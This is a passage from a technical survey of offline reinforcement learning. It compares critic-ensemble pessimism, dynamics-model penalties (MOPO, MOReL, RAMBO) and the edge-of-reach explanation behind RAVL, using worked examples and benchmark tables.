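| large-play | 72.6 | 39.6 | 0 | 42.0 | 52.3 |
| large-diverse | 71.4 | 47.5 | 0 | 30.3 | 64.0 |
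| Average | 83.6 | 63.0 | 0 | 57.2 | 78.4 |

SAC-N and EDAC, which both use shared minimum targets, did not reach the goal on any AntMaze dataset with any seed. Simple imitation reached it about half the time in the smallest maze. The comparison with MSG is indirect because the benchmark used a later release of the datasets. Tarasov and colleagues took their settings from the original papers where they could, but An and colleagues had not tuned SAC-N or EDAC for AntMaze.

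Ghasemipour and colleagues made a more direct comparison by changing only the targets in their own code, a two-line difference. On the medium and large mazes, both versions with shared targets failed completely, whether they used four or 64 critics. These versions had only two seeds per setting, but chance is unlikely to explain failure in all of them.

MSG's success comes only partly from the ensemble. On five of the six AntMaze datasets, its best setting with 64 critics included the extra CQL-style training term. Its scores also come from the best of eight settings, chosen by their results in the simulator.

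It isn't clear from the scores whether the shared targets made the estimates too high or too low. Excessive pessimism is plausible because the reward in AntMaze comes only at the end of a long route. Ghasemipour and colleagues rescaled the rewards to −2 at every step and 2 at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 300 steps away, being one step closer adds only about 0.1 to the discounted return. Small differences between the penalties on two actions could accumulate over many steps and easily reverse the ranking of the actions.

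### Shared targets on other tasks

Shared targets do well on locomotion. In Tarasov and colleagues' benchmark, EDAC had the highest locomotion average of the ten methods, and SAC-N came third, behind ReBRAC. So the theorem describes an error that can occur, but doesn't show that it usually ruins the policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues consider the locomotion datasets close to imitation data, with a narrow range of behaviour. A policy can do well on such data without combining pieces of many recordings.

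In Ghasemipour and colleagues' own locomotion experiments, the shared minimum with four critics performed on a par with MSG according to the conference paper, but only on a par with a single critic according to a separate version. With 64 critics, its performance dropped significantly on seven of the 12 datasets, while MSG's did not change. Part of the drop may come from too strong a penalty, since An and colleagues took the minimum over fewer critics on most halfcheetah and walker2d datasets. MSG avoids this problem because its designer sets the multiplier separately from the number of critics. Sharing the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation did worse than using a single critic, even with an ensemble of four.

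Shared targets can work well on navigation tasks. In Maze2D, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, SAC-N had the best average in the benchmark. It scored 130.6, 88.6 and 204.8 on the three datasets, higher than the 101.1, 57.0 and 159.3 that Ghasemipour and colleagues report for MSG on the same release. On the robotic-hand tasks, however, SAC-N averaged 12.4 and EDAC 18.8, far below the 48.2 for imitation.

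ReBRAC also trains its two critics towards a shared minimum, yet it averaged 78.4 on AntMaze. Shared targets can therefore work there when the ensemble is small and another safeguard supplies part of the pessimism, in this case a penalty for departing from the data.

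## Ensembles of dynamics models: penalties, stops and adversarial models

The methods covered so far apply pessimism to learned values. Others apply it to a learned dynamics model. They alter the rewards or transitions that the model generates, then train an agent on the altered rollouts with an ordinary algorithm. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward, MOReL ends the rollout when the models in the ensemble disagree too much, and RAMBO trains the model to lower the policy's expected return.

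### How a policy exploits a wrong model

A dynamics model can be accurate on nearly every recorded transition and still contain a few errors that raise a policy's imagined return. Suppose the model, like the critics in an earlier example, wrongly predicts that a very large torque gives more speed without a fall. A randomly chosen policy would seldom encounter this error, but policy optimisation favours actions with high imagined returns, so it moves towards errors that overstate returns and away from errors that understate them. Like value estimates, the model's predictions are therefore too favourable along the optimised policy's rollouts, even if its errors average zero over the data.

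In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated walking and running tasks in a learned model with no safeguard. At first these policies did about as well as the model-free offline methods of the time. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, performance fell quickly after a few hundred policy updates, even though the data and the model had not changed.

Without added safeguards for offline data, a dynamics model is still a better starting point than a critic alone. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an online method that trains a SAC agent on short model rollouts from recorded states. Used offline without changes, MBPO averaged 23.5 over 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, while SAC without a model averaged 4.1. One likely reason is that a dynamics model trains on recorded outcomes, whereas a critic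 trains towards its own estimates.

### MOPO: from model error to a lower bound

MOPO adds a reward penalty to MBPO. Its justification starts from an exact expression for how much a model misjudges a policy. Let η(π) be the true return of policy π and η̂(π) its return in the learned model. For each state and action, define

G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] under the model − E[V(s′)] under the true dynamics,

where V is the true value of following π. If the reward function is known, the telescoping lemma states that

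η̂(π) − η(π) = γ E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the average is over π's rollouts in the model.

To prove this, let W_j be the expected return of a policy that spends its first j steps in the model and the rest in the real environment. W₀ is the true return, and W_j approaches the model's return as j grows. W_j and W_{j+1} differ only in whether the model or the environment generates one transition, so their difference is γ^(j+1) times the average G at that step. The intermediate returns cancel in the sum of these differences.

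The lemma implies that a model error at a state and action matters only if the policy visits them in the model, and only as far as the error changes the value of the next state. But G depends on the unknown true value function, so Yu and colleagues replace G with an upper bound on its size. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ). Let d(s, a) be the most that the average of a function with values between −1 and 1 can change when the predicted next-state distribution replaces the true one. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. Then G is at most d(s, a) × r_max/(1 − γ) in size.

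The theory now assumes an error estimator u(s, a) that is at least as large as d(s, a) everywhere. The agent trains on the penalised reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γr_max/(1 − γ).

Under this assumption, every policy's return in the penalised model is at most its return in the real environment.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, which gives λ = 9. A runner at its recorded pace earns 0.8 at every step, for a discounted total of 8. The model predicts that a long leap, which also earns 0.8, always leads to a faster pace worth 10, so the leap is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8 in the model. In reality the runner falls half the time and earns nothing more, so the leap is worth only 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3. An agent that maximizes value in the model leaps, and gets 2.7 less than it would at its recorded pace. The model assigns half of the probability to the wrong outcome, so d =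 1. If u is also 1, the penalty of 9 lowers the leap's value to 0.8, and the agent keeps its recorded pace.

The same penalty can make the agent reject a good action. If the runner fell only 15 per cent of the time, the leap would be worth 8.45 and the agent should take it. The model's error would be 0.3 and the penalty 2.7, which would lower the model's estimate of the leap's value from 9.8 to 7.1. The agent would then reject the leap even though the error estimate is correct. The penalty is too large because the bound allows for values from −10 to 10, while values in this task lie between 0 and 10.

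### Gain against risk

Yu and colleagues also compare the learned policy π̂ with every alternative. Let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. If π̂ is the best policy in the penalised model, then

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π.

The term λε(π) appears twice because the model may undervalue π by that much and the penalty then subtracts it again.

If π is the behaviour policy, the model should be accurate along its path and ε(π) small, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as the recorded behaviour. A policy further from the data improves the guarantee only if its higher return outweighs its larger possible error. Suppose three policies have true returns of 50, 70 and 90, with λε equal to 1, 8 and 30. Subtracting 2λε from each return gives lower bounds of 48, 54 and 30. The theorem's guarantee holds for all three, so the learned policy's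 true return is at least 54, and the designer does not have to decide in advance how far the policy may stray from the data.

### What MOPO subtracts in practice

The guarantee depends on an estimator that never understates the model's error, but Yu and colleagues do not have one.

1. Seven networks each learn to predict a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. The five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions will generate the rollouts.
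2. A rollout starts from a recorded state. The actor picks an action, and one of the five networks, drawn at random, generates the next state and reward.
3. The algorithm combines each network's predicted standard deviations across the state dimensions into a single number σᵢ, and the largest of these numbers becomes u.
4. It stores the imagined transition with the reward r̂ − λ maxᵢ σᵢ, and the rollout continues, typically for one or five steps in total.
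5. SAC trains on batches that contain 5 per cent recorded and 95 per cent imagined transitions.

Yu and colleagues chose the maximum rather than the mean "to be more conservative and robust", and they acknowledge that it "lacks theoretical guarantees". They also tune λ, because the theoretical value applies only to a true error bound. On the D4RL datasets, they chose values between 0.5 and 5.

Since r̂ and λ are the same for every network, the penalised reward equals the lowest of the values r̂ − λσᵢ. The most uncertain network therefore sets the penalty. MOPO does not take a minimum over returns, because it never computes a policy's return under each network. If one of the five networks predicts with high confidence that the robot will fall, its prediction affects about a fifth of the imagined steps, but it does not raise the penalty or rule out the action.

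MOPO's penalty, u, also doesn't measure disagreement between the networks. In the earlier example, two networks predict speeds of 1.0 and 3.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and u is only 0.1. If both networks instead make the same noisy prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.5, u is 0.5. The penalty would be five times larger for harmless noise than for disagreement caused by missing data. This weakness is harder to see in the locomotion tasks because their dynamics are deterministic, so a large predicted variance there mostly reflects difficulty in fitting the data.

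### Which part of the penalty matters

Yu and colleagues tested variants of the penalty on two D4RL datasets and two new tasks. In the new tasks, the data come from a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant that learned to run forwards, but the reward now favours jumping for the half-cheetah and running at a 30-degree angle for the ant. The table gives average raw returns over six seeds, with standard deviations.

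| Penalty | halfcheetah-medium-replay | walker2d-medium-replay | Jumping half-cheetah | Ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | not tested | 3,819 ± 136 | not tested |

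The penalty matters most where the task requires unfamiliar behaviour. On the ant task, the agent learned almost nothing without it. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the penalty made the results more consistent but did not change the average return.

The choice between predicted variance and disagreement made no difference on the D4RL datasets. Predicted variance did 12 per cent better on both new tasks, but this is only suggestive given the variation between seeds. Using the true prediction error as the penalty, which is possible only with a simulator, raised the return by 9 per cent on one task and lowered it slightly on the other. A perfect measure of prediction error need not be the best penalty because, by the telescoping lemma, the error matters only through its effect on value.

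On the jumping task, Yu and colleagues also tried basing the penalty on the ensemble's average predicted standard deviation instead of the largest. The returns were 4,141 with the maximum and 4,166 with the average, over three seeds each. On this task, at least, the gain came from having a penalty and did not depend on using the maximum.

Under the new rewards, the best episodes in MOPO's data scored 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for the 30-degree run, and MOPO beat both. It scored below the best recorded episode at larger angles: 2,571 against 3,169 at 45 degrees, 841 against 1,954 at 60 degrees, and −503 against 839 at 90 degrees.

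### MOReL: ending the rollout where models disagree

MOReL divides states and actions into known and unknown ones. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks from different starting weights and measure their largest pairwise disagreement,

disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ over all pairs i and j,

where fᵢ is network i's predicted next state. If this exceeds a threshold, the pair (s, a) counts as unknown. The rollout then moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a low reward of −κ. Otherwise the model and the reward stay as they are.

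This stopping rule comes closer to requiring unanimity than MOPO's penalty does. A state and action count as known only if the predictions of every pair of networks differ by no more than the threshold, so a single outlying prediction is enough to end the rollout. The rule checks only whether the predictions are similar, not whether the predicted outcome is good, so the rollout continues if all four networks predict the same fall.

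The theoretical version assumes a detector that marks a state and action as known only if the model is guaranteed to be accurate there. A policy's value in the pessimistic model can then exceed its true value only by a small error term, but it can fall far below it. Apart from errors that shrink with more data and computation, the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most

[2r_max/(1 − γ)] × E[γ^T],

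where T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches something unknown. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this is 181 if T is 10, 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. All returns lie between −100 and 100, so the first of these bounds rules out almost nothing. Kidambi and colleagues also construct tasks in which any offline method must lose nearly as much as their bound allows.

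A hard stop and a soft penalty can lead to different choices. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a familiar gait earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100. A single unfamiliar step, where the networks' disagreement is 0.3, earns 1 and leads to a familiar region worth 120. A soft penalty of 20 times the disagreement subtracts 6 once, which leaves this route worth about 114, so the agent takes it. Yu and colleagues see this as the advantage of a soft penalty, since a policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar ground. Under MOReL with κ = 1, the route is worth −98 if the threshold is 0.25 and about 120 if it is 0.35, so a small change in the threshold reverses the agent's choice.

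The soft penalty is sometimes stricter than MOReL. Suppose another gait earns 1.2 at every step, with a constant disagreement of 0.02. The soft penalty subtracts 0.4 from each step's reward and lowers the total from 120 to 80, so the agent rejects the gait. MOReL counts every step as known and accepts the gait.

In experiments with five seeds, MOReL improved almost steadily where the unprotected version collapsed, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose much above its real performance. Data quality still limited its performance. On Ant, MOReL scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from an untrained one.

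### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

MOPO and MOReL both depend on the networks' uncertainty estimates and leave the model's predictions unchanged, except for MOReL's jump to HALT. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) changes the predictions and uses no uncertainty estimate. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return under the worst model that still fits the data. The model has to fit only the recorded transitions, so it may predict anything elsewhere. If the true dynamics are among the models that fit, a policy's worst-case return cannot exceed its true return.

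Finding the worst model exactly is impractical, so RAMBO alternates between updating the agent and updating the model. The model trains to reduce the loss

L = λV(π) − E[log T̂(s′, r | s, a)],

where V(π) is the current policy's value in the model, T̂ is the probability that the model gives to an outcome, and the average is over the recorded transitions. The second term rewards accurate predictions, and the first rewards predictions that are bad for the policy.

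To lower V(π), the algorithm generates rollouts and compares the value of each imagined outcome, r + γV(s′), with the critic's estimate Q(s, a). It makes outcomes with values above the estimate less likely and those with values below it more likely.

Because λ is tiny (0.0003 in most experiments), the data largely determine the model's predictions wherever they exist. Suppose the model gives a leap a 90 per cent chance of landing upright, worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of a fall, worth 0. If the data contain many such leaps and 90 per cent of them succeeded, the loss is lowest when the model lowers the chance of success by about 0.03 percentage points. If the data contain no such leaps, they can't counteract the first term, and training keeps lowering the chance of success towards zero. In a real network the two cases share weights, so the contrast is less sharp.

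RAMBO also has an ensemble of five networks, but it trains all of them adversarially and draws one at random for each rollout. Its pessimism comes from this training, not from a minimum or from disagreement. This may help when all the networks share an error. If five independently trained networks all extrapolate that the leap succeeds, their disagreement is small and MOReL lets the rollout continue. Adversarial training can still change all five predictions to falls, but it does so without evidence that the runner would fall, and it would do the same to a leap that really works.

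Rigter and colleagues compared the methods on 12 locomotion and six AntMaze datasets. They included COMBO, which combines model rollouts with a training term like CQL's and also needs no uncertainty estimate.

| Method | Locomotion average | AntMaze average |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, best of three settings | 68.9 | 11.2 |
| RAMBO, setting chosen without test runs | 65.5 | 6.3 |
| RAMBO without adversarial training | 57.9 | 7.6 |
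| MOReL | 64.4 | 0 |
| COMBO | 64.1 | 22.9 |
| MOPO | 34.5 | 0 |
| CQL (no dynamics model) | 64.0 | 50.6 |

Adversarial training raised the locomotion average by 11 points. The gain came from eight of the 12 datasets, because the best of the three settings had λ = 0 on the other four (three walker2d datasets and halfcheetah-random). Rigter and colleagues suggest that future work should identify which problems need no such correction.

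RAMBO's lead over MOReL and COMBO is small, and it depends partly on using test runs in the simulator to choose the best setting. The second row reports results for the setting whose value estimates were lowest and most stable during training, a choice that needs no test runs. A larger λ could make training unstable and drive the value estimates to extreme negative numbers.

The timing of pessimism may matter as well as its strength. RAMBO's value estimates start out optimistic and fall gradually as the model changes. In a one-step task with several separate clusters of recorded actions, COMBO's penalty created local peaks in the value estimates from the start, and the policy could get stuck on a poor one. RAMBO got stuck less often, and its average reward over 20 seeds was 1.49, compared with 1.41 for COMBO.

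### How well the penalties track real errors

MOPO and MOReL can work only if their uncertainty estimates are large where the model is wrong. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested this in two ways on HalfCheetah and Hopper in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on data from other policies. In the other, they reproduced exploitation by training policies in the model without a penalty and keeping the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then repeated each imagined step in the simulator to see the true outcome.

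The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true squared error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks all the errors correctly, and 0 means it has no relation to them.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
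| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the networks' predicted noise with the spread of their mean predictions. It was slightly better than either maximum in all four tests. Two other penalties from earlier work had correlations of 0.13 or less on HalfCheetah.

The fall from about 0.8 to 0.6 on HalfCheetah matters because an agent needs the penalty on rollouts that exploit the model's errors. Even these figures may be too favourable, because the policies tested had trained without a penalty. Training on penalised rewards can push a policy towards errors that the penalty misses.

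A hard stop depends on the penalty being able to pick out the worst errors. When Lu and colleagues treated the largest 1 per cent of errors as the cases to detect, each of the three penalties in the table was higher for a random large error than for a random smaller one 92 or 93 per cent of the time. But large errors were so rare that false alarms outnumbered correct ones. The average precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over possible thresholds, was between 0.20 and 0.26. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the worst errors would therefore also end many rollouts where the model was accurate.

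The penalties detected model errors better than they detected distance from the data, and could be low for unfamiliar states and actions. Lu and colleagues regard this as a possible strength, because the agent can use unfamiliar actions whose outcomes the model predicts correctly. A method that penalises every departure from the data rules out these actions.

Penalties that use a maximum grow with the size of the ensemble, a practical drawback they share with the minimum over critics. If the networks' predictions of one quantity are independent and normally distributed, the largest pairwise difference averages 2.1 standard deviations for four networks and 3.1 for ten. A designer who adds networks must therefore retune λ or the threshold. The ensemble standard deviation changes much less with the number of networks.

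Lu and colleagues ran an automated search for each locomotion dataset over the type of penalty, its weight, the number of networks and the rollout length. This tuning raised the average score from 34.2, for their own version of MOPO, to 65.2. On hopper-medium-expert, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with a penalty weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps, both far outside the range that Yu and colleagues had searched. The selected penalty was the ensemble standard deviation or its square on nine of the 12 datasets, and the largest predicted variance on the other three.

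The tuned average is about the same as MOReL's 64.4, so MOPO's low scores are not evidence that a soft penalty is worse than a hard stop. But the tuning relied on test runs in the simulator. A single setting for all 12 datasets (the ensemble standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted weight) averaged 49.0.

### Beyond the locomotion tasks

Model-based methods that score well on locomotion have not done as well on other tasks. On the robotic-hand dataset pen-human, Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's score from 6.2 to 19.0 by tuning, but CQL, which uses no model, scored 37.5. They suspect that the models fail to capture rare rewards. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive on AntMaze and run into walls.

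Jackson and colleagues compared ten methods within fixed tuning ranges and found the same pattern. On every dataset outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower and did not beat imitation, no matter how many test episodes the designer could use. Changing the agent's training algorithm helped, and a combination of MOPO's model and ReBRAC beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets.

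Jackson and colleagues also point out that earlier model-based methods took the rule for ending an episode directly from the simulator. For Hopper and Walker2d, the designer therefore supplies the exact definition of a fall, which the model would otherwise have to learn from data. Without this rule, an agent could exploit the model's errors about when an episode ends as well as its errors about movement.

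Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO earned 13,485 on average, compared with 11,709 for BEAR, a method that keeps the policy within the range of the recorded actions. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 3,901, the difference is not clear. The best recorded episode earned 15,986, and an agent that could experiment online earned 25,716.

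On a physical robot, sensor and terrain noise would make MOPO's predicted variance reflect both randomness and missing data. A designer also could not run hundreds of trial policies to tune λ. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, report success on real robots with a dynamics model that accounts for its own uncertainty. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists their work as a workshop paper, so their result is early evidence.

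## What dynamics penalties correct when rollouts are short

The theory behind MOPO and MOReL treats offline learning as online learning in an imperfect simulator. On that view, the penalty compensates for the model's errors, so an agent with a perfect model would need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The agent did far worse on most datasets.

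### Better dynamics, worse policies

Under the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero. MOBILE, a method from 2023, penalises differences among the models' estimates of the Bellman target. Without its penalty, each method reduces to a SAC agent with two critics, trained on short rollouts from recorded states. Sims and colleagues therefore use one set of runs to represent every method of this type. The table compares these runs with MOBILE's D4RL scores under a learned model, averaged over six seeds.

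| Dataset | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

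The average over the nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. The drop on halfcheetah-medium was smaller than the variation between seeds. The entries for halfcheetah-medium and medium-replay under the true dynamics are identical, including their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error. SAC trained directly on the data without a model also performs adequately on halfcheetah-medium and fails on the medium datasets for hopper and walker2d, which suggests that the two failures are related.

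In a second experiment, on walker2d-medium-expert, Sims and colleagues mixed the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the mixture approached the true dynamics. Retuning its penalty weight over values from 1 to 200 didn't prevent this, because a larger weight can't help once the uncertainty it multiplies is close to zero.

### A value that training never corrects

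The only remaining difference from online learning is the length of the rollouts. An online agent plays whole episodes, while MOPO and similar methods stop after k steps, often one or five, to keep prediction errors from accumulating. To see why this matters, suppose state A leads to B, B to C, and C to D, the dataset contains only A and B, and k is 2.

1. One rollout visits A, B and C. Another visits B, C and D.
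2. Together they supply the transitions A→B, B→C and C→D. Each one trains the value of its first state towards the reward plus the discounted value of its second state.
3. C is the last state of the first rollout, but the second rollout continues from it, so C's value also gets trained.
4. D only ever appears as a second state. Its value enters the target for C, but no transition starts from D, so nothing corrects it.

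Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state because some policy reaches it at the last step of a rollout and no policy reaches it sooner. Collecting more rollouts doesn't help, since every rollout that reaches D stops there. An online agent would continue from D and learn its value.

If D is worth 50 and the critic's estimate is 80, the error of 30 adds 29.7 to the target for C and then passes back to B and A. An error at the last state of a k-step rollout is multiplied by γᵏ by the time it reaches the start. With γ = 0.99, 95 per cent of the error remains after five steps and less than 1 per cent after 500.

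The actor makes the problem worse because it steers towards the edge-of-reach states with the most inflated values. D's error would stay at 30 in a table, but in a network states share weights, so raising the estimate for C can also raise the estimate for D. Suppose each extra point at C adds 1.02 points at D. Every round of updates then multiplies the excess by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, and after 1,000 rounds the excess is about 17,000 times as large.

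This resembles the problem of out-of-distribution actions in model-free learning. Model rollouts solve that problem by supplying the current policy's own actions, but short rollouts leave some states from which the agent has tried no action.

With a learned model and no penalty, value estimates on walker2d-medium-expert rose above 10¹⁰. The measured rewards rule out the usual explanation, that the agent exploits places where the model predicts rewards that are too high. Rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to justify such estimates, but Sims and colleagues measured an average of 3.96 in both the model and the true environment. At that rate, even an endless run is worth only about 400. On the other two datasets they checked, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones. The model could still cause the growth by predicting impossible states that the critic overvalues.

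### Correcting 0.4 per cent of the states

Sims and colleagues tested the explanation directly with a task in which the agent moves a point around a plane. The action is added to the point's position, and rollouts start from random positions in a square. The agent trained with the true dynamics on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes.

Performance improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of data collection and training). The policy then began to head toward states whose values had never been trained. After about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy went to an arbitrary state at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

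In another run, the experimenters replaced the critic's values with the correct ones, but only at edge-of-reach states. This affected 0.4 per cent of the states over the course of training, and the agent then learned a good policy. Because the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the result is strong evidence that the critic's errors at those states caused the earlier failure in this task. The correction isn't a practical remedy, since it requires knowing the true values.

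### RAVL: the minimum over critics inside a model

The practical remedy, reach-aware value learning (RAVL), drops the dynamics penalty and applies pessimism to the values instead. Like EDAC, it trains all its critics towards a shared minimum target and includes a term that pushes their gradients apart. It uses ten critics on every locomotion dataset except hopper-medium-expert, where it uses 30. No critic receives a target for an edge-of-reach state, so the critics tend to disagree there and the minimum is low. In the two-dimensional task, their estimates varied much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the run with corrected values.

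EDAC takes the same minimum but learns directly from the dataset, so the minimum restricts the policy more. Suppose the runner in the dataset always takes short strides and the new policy takes long ones. EDAC has no outcomes for long strides, so its critics disagree about them and the minimum lowers their estimated value. RAVL's model generates those outcomes and all the critics train on them, so their estimates for long strides agree more closely. The minimum then stays low mainly for states that appear only at the end of a rollout.

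This freedom depends on the model predicting long strides correctly. If it wrongly predicts that the runner stays upright, every critic learns from the same false outcome, so taking the minimum over the critics offers little protection.

| Dataset | EDAC | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 65.9 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 61.3 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
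| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 106.3 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 101.6 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 101.0 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 110.7 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 92.5 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 87.1 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 114.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 93.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

RAVL remains stable under the true dynamics. With a learned model, it scores about 13 points more than EDAC on two of the halfcheetah datasets but scores lower on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium. Over all 12 locomotion datasets, including the random ones, the two have similar averages, 77.3 for RAVL and 76.0 for EDAC, while MOBILE averages 80.0. Sims and colleagues estimate that RAVL needs about 70 per cent less training time than MOBILE, mainly because it converges in fewer epochs on most datasets.

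RAVL still needs tuning. For the true dynamics, Sims and colleagues retuned the weight on EDAC's term, raising it from 1 to 200 on walker2d-medium-expert. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the score ranged from 61.7 to 74.9 across the three weights they tried, although they describe the method as insensitive to this choice.

### Did the earlier penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties have mainly been correcting edge-of-reach values "indirectly and unintentionally". This is plausible because model uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states are also likely to be far from it. In the four-state example, a penalty of 40 on the step from C to D outweighs the 29.7 points of excess value, so the agent avoids D. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks, but D's value stays inflated.

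Their direct evidence for this overlap is modest. They found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics on three datasets. Even at 0.49, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Lu and colleagues had found rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.78 between MOPO's penalty and the model's actual errors. The tests differ, but the results give no reason to think that the penalty tracks edge-of-reach states better than it tracks the errors it was designed for.

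RAVL's scores with a learned model are better evidence. If model errors were the main problem on these datasets, an agent with no dynamics penalty should do badly, but RAVL comes within 3 points of MOBILE. This supports the conclusion for D4RL locomotion, where models predict short rollouts accurately. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's dynamics are easy to learn and that model error is a separate problem, which could be addressed by adding a dynamics penalty to RAVL. They kept such a penalty in tests where the agent learns from images because it improved performance. In those tests, RAVL averaged 37.6 and the method it builds on averaged 35.5, a small difference given the variation between seeds.

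The claim that all existing penalty methods fail under the true dynamics is too broad. MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps, over which an error at the last state almost disappears. Jackson and colleagues note that MOReL reaches such lengths only after extensive tuning of its disagreement threshold, but a version that reaches them is not equivalent to the short-rollout agent in the experiment. The experiment also doesn't cover COMBO, which lowers value estimates directly and would still apply a penalty with a perfect model.

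Later work supports the basic mechanism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* trains a different kind of agent, one with a memory of the episode, in learned models without a penalty. Its rollouts stop when the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold. Lowering that threshold, which shortens the rollouts, cut the average score over the 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe overestimation in the failed runs. Its remedy is to keep rollouts long instead of taking a minimum over critics.

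The same experiments suggest that a penalty can also correct something other than the effects of short rollouts. With long rollouts, adding a penalty raised the score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8 and on hopper-random from 24.5 to 48.2. Short rollouts probably don't explain these gains, although the threshold still ends some rollouts early. But across the 12 datasets, the best fixed penalty weight left the average almost unchanged, at 80.4. The paper also describes ADM-v2, a 2026 method that runs rollouts for full episodes. Long rollouts helped ADM-v2 most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could lower performance when it was light. This pattern would be expected if the penalty was limiting the damage from accumulated model errors.

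Other recent papers keep the older explanation. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) attributes the poor performance of unpenalised training to inevitable model errors. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* trains the model itself to be pessimistic, so that it predicts next states with values close to the lowest in a set of plausible next states. It proves that Q-values stay bounded during rollouts, provided that the training loss generalises to the imagined data and that values don't vary too much within the set.

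A single method can also address both problems. *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2025) does this for software that bids for advertising space. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the models disagree. To guard against predicted states with inflated Q-values, it computes the best action's value in each of several predicted next states and uses the lowest. Because this minimum is taken over predicted states and not critics, it can miss an error that inflates the values of all those states.

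## When pessimism is provably the right choice

The main guarantees for pessimism, such as MOPO's theorem, assume that the penalty is at least as large as the error of every estimate. Under that assumption, they bound the loss of an agent that chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound.

### Two arms, one of them barely tried

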